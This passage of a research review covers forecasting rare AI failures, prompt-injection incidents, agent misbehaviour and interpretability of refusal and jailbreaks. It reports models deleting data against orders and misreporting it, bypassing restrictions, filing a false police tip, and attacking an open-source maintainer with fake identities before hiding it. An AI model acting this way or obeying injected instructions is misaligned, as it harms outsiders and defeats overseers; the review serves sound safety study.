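All these prompts came from one language model following fixed instructions. Real messages are more varied, and the forecasts do worse on them. Schwarzer and Niekum used messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose because the error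 was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the worst case among only 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors to the shape of the tail. If high scores become rare more slowly than the line assumes, the forecast is too low. The forecast can also fail when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the sample. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from a powerful automated attack. A sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the weaker attacks, and fitting it differently would not help because the sample contains no information about the stronger attack.

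To improve the forecasts, they fine-tuned the model until its worst failures fell on the forecast line. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small sample and a large remainder, forecast the remainder from the sample, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. A version designed to change the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages.

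Training a model on a risk score can make the score misleading, for instance if the model learns to reveal the password later in its answer, beyond the part the score measures. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version of the experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer answers, and the trained model leaked it in none.

### Replaying real conversations

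OpenAI's approach avoids extrapolation by collecting a very large and realistic sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The rate of each kind is the forecast. After release, the team runs the same checks on real traffic to test the forecast.

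The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The team compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six errors made by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, which the test never elicited from any model, so it could not detect a change.

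In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others in every release, so even a forecast of no change would correlate well with the actual rates.

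The team compared the simulation with that forecast for GPT-5.4 and found no support for its registered hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better on average. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers cannot know beforehand which behaviours will change, so it is hard to decide when to rely on the simulation. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

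| Kind of content | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

For harassment, the old rate was a much better predictor than the forecast. A simulation of GPT-5.2 also gave too low a rate, 37.6 against an actual 56.0, so the method seems to undercount harassment consistently. Comparing two simulations partly cancels a consistent error, which may explain why the method predicts the direction of a change better than the rate itself.

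The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. When they removed this source of error by comparing simulations only with each other, the largest discrepancy was a factor of about 2.5. If they are right, better engineering could prevent most of the large errors.

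The team registered its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. After the release, but before looking at the results, the team improved the simulation and revised its forecasts. It later corrected two mistakes in the baselines that had made the simulation look better by comparison. After these corrections, the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts in predicting rates was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the team says this result should not count as confirmatory.

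Replaying conversations can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before the model's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI says the method cannot measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

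### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A forecast based on test results can be wrong if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test, or its tendency to reason about being in one. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2. Separate copies of the model read complete conversations and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for traditional tests, which included coding benchmarks, mathematics problems and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive.

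The traditional tests were often easy to spot from their format, for example because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations that the copies misclassified as tests, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about tests while it works. The model explicitly mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in the two groups of alignment tests. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones. This measure would miss cases where the model recognised a test but didn't write that down.

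Realism is harder for agents, because an agent's next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model was given a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to identify the real one. With basic imitation, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

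### Forecasts from public conversations

Only a model's developer has access to users' recent private conversations with it. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could use the public WildChat dataset instead. They had recent OpenAI models write new final replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in real traffic.

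Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were also right about which of two models would show more of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

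The method's errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to tool use, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short conversations from before agents were common, so it would be a poor basis for forecasting how an email assistant will behave.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four developers by how often a judge found anything misaligned in their replies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial high-stakes scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may carry information about serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary failures such as making things up, but the ranking alone cannot show which explanation is right.

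### Sampling that seeks out rare failures

Rare-event samplers estimate a failure's probability without waiting for it to happen by chance. Most of those published for language models in 2026 estimate the probability that a fixed prompt produces a certain kind of answer. Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method is one of the easiest to follow, and a small invented example shows how it works.

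1. The model begins 100 answers to the same prompt. Each carries a weight of 0.01, so the weights add up to 1.
2. After a few words, the method pauses and sorts the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in a failure. Suppose 98 look harmless and two look worrying. The groups have total weights of 0.98 and 0.02.
3. The method now gives each group 50 places. It fills them by drawing at random from the group's partial answers, so it copies the two worrying ones many times and drops many of the harmless ones. Each group's weight stays the same, so every worrying copy now has a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004.
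4. The model continues all 100 answers. The method can repeat the sorting and copying several times before they are complete.
5. At the end, the method adds up the weights of the answers that failed. If five of the worrying copies end in failure and nothing else does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

An ordinary sample of 100 answers would usually contain no failures at that rate. The method's estimate is correct on average even if it sorts the answers badly, because the model writes every word with its normal probabilities and the weights account for the copying. Bad sorting only makes individual estimates vary more.

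Liu and colleagues found that sorting works best if it relies first on the model's internal activity and later on a program that scores the text for harm, because the first few words of an answer often reveal little. They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, the chance of a toxic story was about 1 in 80,000, based on a million ordinary samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method came within 5% of that figure on average. The same number of ordinary samples would include no toxic story 84% of the time.

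Single runs varied widely around the averages. In the most efficient version, the standard deviation was about one and a half times the estimate. That version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Sorting by the harm score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling. The reference value is also uncertain, because a million samples at that rate contain only about 13 toxic stories.

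Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a different model and corrects for the difference. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Each harmful answer from the copy then counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe copy.

A failing answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original model therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering.

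An unsafe copy is specialised for the kind of failure its makers had in mind. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling, Angell's importance sampling underestimated the new probability by 58%, while the best versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2%. A company that changes its definition of harm could therefore reuse its old Weighted Ensemble samples but might have to repeat the importance sampling.

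*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique adapted from statistical physics to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The technique repeatedly cuts a finished story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps the new version with a probability chosen to favour unusual results.

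Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by searching the model's internal activity instead of its possible inputs. So far they have done this only for single tokens, in models with one to four layers. They find that their method is often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but that an older method that tends to overestimate can be the better choice if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

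Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompt instead of the answer and need no access to the model's weights. Their method selects the worst fraction of a set of prompts, such as a tenth, generates more like them, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth in each of five rounds, the final prompts represent the worst 1 in 100,000 of the original distribution. They used the method to study excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are strings of tokens derived from random numbers, so the team warns that the results compare models under a common standard and do not estimate how often users will see the problem.

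Rare failures are even harder to forecast for agents, because a failure may develop over many steps. Ideally, a sampler would guide its search using the probability, at each step, that the run will end in failure. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that this probability at the first step is exactly what the sampler is meant to estimate. Training another model to predict it would require examples of failures, which are too rare in ordinary runs. The paper therefore uses a rougher signal to guide the search and keeps that signal separate from the definition of failure.

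### Forecasts when someone is attacking

A forecast of how often a deployed model will fail assumes that future prompts will resemble those in the sample. An attacker can break this assumption. In the worked example, one prompt in 100,000 had an elicitation probability of 16%. Ordinary users would send such a prompt once in 100,000 messages, but an attacker who finds it can send it ten times and have an 83% chance of at least one success.

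Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst failures, if the deployment is large enough. When their sample contained only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training the model on both kinds fixed this, but developers cannot train on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

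The attacker may not need much skill to find a better prompt. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective wording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Their worst-case forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate, but most of those prompts were rewordings of requests already in the sample, which is a much easier test than predicting a new kind of attack.

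Jones and colleagues state that they studied attackers who do not adapt. Their forecasts can still describe an attacker who keeps drawing prompts at random from a known program. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually do better, as Nasr's team showed with adaptive searches. The forecast is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum for what a determined attacker can achieve.

Forecasting can also help defenders plan their own attack tests. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

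Deployment simulation includes any attacks people tried on the previous model, but not those they will develop for the new one. The ChatGPT study also left out conversations with attached files, where an outsider could plant instructions. The owner of an email assistant could therefore learn from the study how often the model misleads ordinary users, but very little about the risk from a hostile message. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to attack tests.

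An estimate for one fixed prompt is the most reliable kind, because it does not depend on who sends the prompt or how often. But it applies only to that exact prompt and the model version tested.

Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously on live traffic, so that a developer can see when the highest ones rise and update the forecast. This would help against attackers who improve gradually, but it would give no warning of an attack that someone had perfected on another model and that worked the first time.

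## Incidents and measurements from systems in use

Agents now read web pages and operate software on the live internet, where some have encountered hostile instructions and others have caused problems with no attacker involved. Reports of hostile cases often blur the difference between researchers' demonstrations that a product can be broken, real attackers' attempts that had no victims, and attacks that harmed someone. Confirmed victims are much harder to find in the published record than demonstrations and attempts.

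The best-documented cases without an attacker come mostly from tests that developers and a government institute ran on the live internet. The agents' actions reached real people, but the test conditions often differed from those in which customers use the same models.

### Web pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, the security press reported that attackers were using websites to try to trick AI agents into paying out cryptocurrency. The original report is *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* by Zscaler, which sells security products. Zscaler found pages with instructions that software could read but human visitors could not see. One page was disguised as documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text said that agents needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The visible text made the same false offer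 to people. The attacker had ten code repositories that linked to similar sites.

This was a real attempt, but Zscaler did not show that any user's agent had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the page requested, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier schemes. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so the evidence does not rule out losses.

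To test the trap, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and ran it with 26 models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This was a demonstration on an agent that Zscaler had deliberately given no spending limit, though Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact". The result also doesn't show on what share of visits each model would pay.

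A spending limit might not have helped much. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attacker may have chosen small sums to stay within such limits and avoid fraud alerts. He recommended that a person approve every payment.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text telling models to treat it as the real site. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they could compare it with the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. A model's vulnerability therefore depended partly on what other content the product supplied.

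### Demonstrations, criminal tools and detection counts

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated and published within about ten days in July 2026. In one, the security firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, read the user's email, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it starts certain built-in tasks, but it did not check whether a person had made the click. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had allowed the agent to act without asking.

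The flaw was in the software around the model. The forged click looked like a request from the model's own user, so even a model that ignored every instruction in web pages and emails could have been exploited. A low attack success rate in an injection test would therefore not have ruled out this problem.

Researchers have demonstrated some attacks on systems in real use. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how Rein Daelman, a researcher at the security firm Aikido Security, targeted the public repository for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Daelman submitted a bug report with hidden instructions, and an agent that processed such reports followed them and leaked access keys. Daelman disclosed the attack, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

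Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools for indirect injection. This is evidence of intent, but not yet of harm.

Check Point, which sells security products, has published one of the few measurements of how often hostile instructions appear. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect injection between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. A detection means only that a filter flagged the text, which may have been an attempted attack, a researcher's test or a false alarm. The count does not show whether any agent followed the instructions.

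False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless prompts, and the share of all prompts it flags rises from 0.2% to 1%. The initial flags could all be false alarms, in which case the true share of attacks rose from zero to about 0.8%. The count could also rise because the filter became more sensitive or the mix of customers changed, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

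But if Check Point's figure is roughly right, agents encounter hostile text regularly. At a rate of 1%, an email assistant that reads 200 messages a day would receive two attacks daily. If 0.2% of attacks succeeded, as in the better results from developers' tests, there would be about one successful attack every 250 days.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent could delete the database only because the product gave it access to live data, so separating the databases protects users' live data even if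 the agent again fails to follow an instruction.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action that Claude models took on real websites. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

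According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Working around a broken link is useful, but a benchmark that scores only whether the agent finishes the task would also reward it for working around a rule, which is harmful.

### How a false tip reached the police

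In the most widely reported of these cases, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. The page had a form for tips from the public and was not written to mislead an agent.

The model then filled in the form as a witness. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

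The permissions allowed the model to send this invented tip. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit sending forms in general. The model therefore had to judge whether a false tip was destructive.

The tip put a false statement in police records. The police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not divert an investigation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

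Anthropic could have caught the model's decision by running the same task on saved copies of web pages, including some with sensitive forms, and checking what the model tried to send. The number of pages needed depends on how often the model invents such statements, which is unknown from a single case. The gap in the permissions was easier to find, since a reviewer could have noticed it by reading the instructions. Blocking all form submissions would have prevented this case, however rare the model's decision was.

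After these discoveries, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### An attack on an open-source project

A more serious case occurred that same month at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was measuring how well agents could find protected data in a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went outside the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. No outsider had attacked the models or told them to do this.

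| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

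The chain of events started with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear to have no permitted solution. That mistake does not fully explain why the model attacked outsiders, because the model sometimes did so when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

UK AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. Customers do not get these models in this configuration.

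The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. UK AISI found no harm from the incident, but acknowledges that in several cases this depended on people's vigilance, not on any technical barrier. The institute discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network.

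A trial run with a simulated internet could have revealed the model's behaviour before it affected anyone. Checking that each task was solvable would have removed one source of pressure towards that behaviour. Limits on network access would still have been needed, because they would have worked even if the trial had missed the behaviour.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but that figure is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

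### What the model said and what it did

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether evidence to the contrary would have stopped the attack. Long-running agents periodically replace their full history with a summary. The UK AISI team took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

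Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the team observed, even after 16 such additions of evidence. The team also asked the model directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person. After about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and harmful.

An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, although 3 of 25 runs continued. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

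Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this is partly because it more often recognised that someone might be testing its alignment, so its result may not carry over to real use.

The models' written reasoning gave limited warning. In runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

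The replay was a simulation, so a model that called it one was correct. It is therefore uncertain how the same model would behave if convinced that the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are not.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports something similar in four other incidents, where Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had instructions saying that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions.

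Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins, but the false police tip came from a task unrelated to hacking. Newer models are not necessarily better. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

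These results matter for anyone who tests an agent by asking it questions. An email assistant might correctly say that forwarding private mail to a stranger is wrong and still forward it during a long task, so its owner needs to test how it behaves while doing the task.

### Why incidents cannot be turned into rates

One confirmed incident is enough to disprove a claim that a failure cannot happen. Estimating how often it happens requires much more. If people use a system *N* times, each use fails with probability *r*, and someone notices and publishes a share *d* of the failures, the expected number of published incidents is

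*N* × *r* × *d*.

A doubling of published incidents could mean that models fail twice as often, that people use them twice as much, or that each failure is twice as likely to become public. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents would raise that likelihood, so the count could rise even while models became safer.

Companies know *N* for their own products but seldom publish it alongside incidents. Even a published total can be the wrong denominator. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like its four break-ins and found no others as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but in many of those transcripts the model had no internet access and could not have broken into anything.

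The share of failures that become known is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Ordinary users have no team to search their logs, and a successful injection may leave no visible sign, as was the case for many in Gray Swan's contest.

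Publication also depends on incentives. Security firms gain customers by publicising attacks, while a company that has lost data may prefer not to disclose it. Anthropic's models appear in many of the cases from 2026, but Anthropic also searched its logs and published what it found. A developer that did neither would have fewer reported cases, even if its models were no safer.

Incident databases can add errors of their own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news articles. The machine-written summary in its entry on the cryptocurrency pages, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's original report does not establish any. A researcher who counted entries in such a database could therefore record an attempted attack as a successful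 one with victims.

Incident totals also depend on the unit counted. The events at UK AISI could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Most totals combine faults in models with faults in the products around them. The forged click in Claude for Chrome required a repair to the extension, and switching to a more robust model would not have removed the flaw. The invented police tip involved both the model's judgement and the permissions it had.

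## What looking inside the model can show

Records of attacks and incidents show what a model did but seldom why, so they reveal little about how it would respond to inputs nobody has tried. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal signals to work out how it produces its answers. If they understood this well enough, they could find dangerous inputs before attackers did. So far, they can explain parts of a model's behaviour and detect some kinds of misuse.

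### Four tests for an explanation

Suppose researchers report that an email assistant forwards mail only when a certain internal signal is active, and that this signal represents a request from the owner. The explanation must pass four tests before the owner can safely conclude that a stranger's message cannot make the assistant forward anything.

| Test | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Does the explanation describe what the model really computes? | Change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes as expected |
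| Coverage | How much of the computation does it account for? | Remove everything the explanation leaves out and measure how much worse the model gets |
| Hostile inputs | Does it hold when someone chooses the input to break it? | Have an attacker who knows the explanation search for exceptions |
| Prediction | Does it foresee failures that nobody used to build it? | Write the predictions down, then run the model |

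An explanation can be accurate but cover too little of the model's computation. If the signal controls 99.9% of forwarding and a different mechanism controls the rest, an attacker only needs to exploit the other mechanism. The signal might also track the owner's wishes perfectly in ordinary mail, but respond to a stranger who imitates the owner's style. Predicting failures in advance matters because researchers can usually find a plausible explanation for a failure they have already seen.

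### A direction that governs refusal

At each token, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers. To find a concept in that list, researchers often look for a "direction", a fixed pattern that can be more or less strongly present. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

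When the team erased this pattern while a model was running, the model answered most of the harmful requests it had refused. Its scores on most general tests hardly changed. When the team added the pattern, the model refused harmless requests.

The behaviour changed in both directions, which is strong evidence that the explanation matches the computation. But the explanation covers only the last step, not how a model decides that a request is harmful, and many jailbreaks work by disrupting that decision. The team did examine one jailbreak string on a model with 1.8 billion weights and found that it weakened the refusal signal. This fits the explanation, although nobody could have used the explanation to list the strings that would work.

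### A jailbreak traced step by step

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) followed the computation in more detail. The team trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using "features", units that each respond to something recognisable. They could then map which features activated which others for a single prompt.

The team checked such maps by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

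One map traced Haiku's response to a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in a puzzle. The model wrote out the word, began to give instructions and then refused. According to the map, separate groups of features produced the parts of the word, and the model did not combine them into a dangerous idea until it had written the whole word. Features that favour grammatical, consistent text then kept the answer going to the end of its sentence, and only then did the model refuse. This is compatible with the finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

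The map is a convincing account of one attack, but it was drawn after the attack had worked. Anthropic's team reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

Imitations also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed this out for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as readable features. Replacing the activity at one layer with the autoencoder's version usually made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, so the features had left out information the model was using.

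### Whether individual neurons are understandable

Researchers built these imitations because the original neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Each of these neurons computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's running internal state. Many appeared to represent several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

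*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first popularised superposition and now considers it ordinary generalisation. On this view, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

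Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used an older model and weaker tools. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it.

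The remaining 2% to 4% is still between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, because Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million of these neurons, or 3.3 million poles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text concerns either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact.

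The strongest numbers come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy comparison. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. These results are good evidence that the descriptions hold beyond the text used to write them. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really do have mixed roles.

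### How much of the model the neurons account for

Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That suggests an auditor could ignore most neurons on any given token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a computation about as compactly as sparse autoencoders do.

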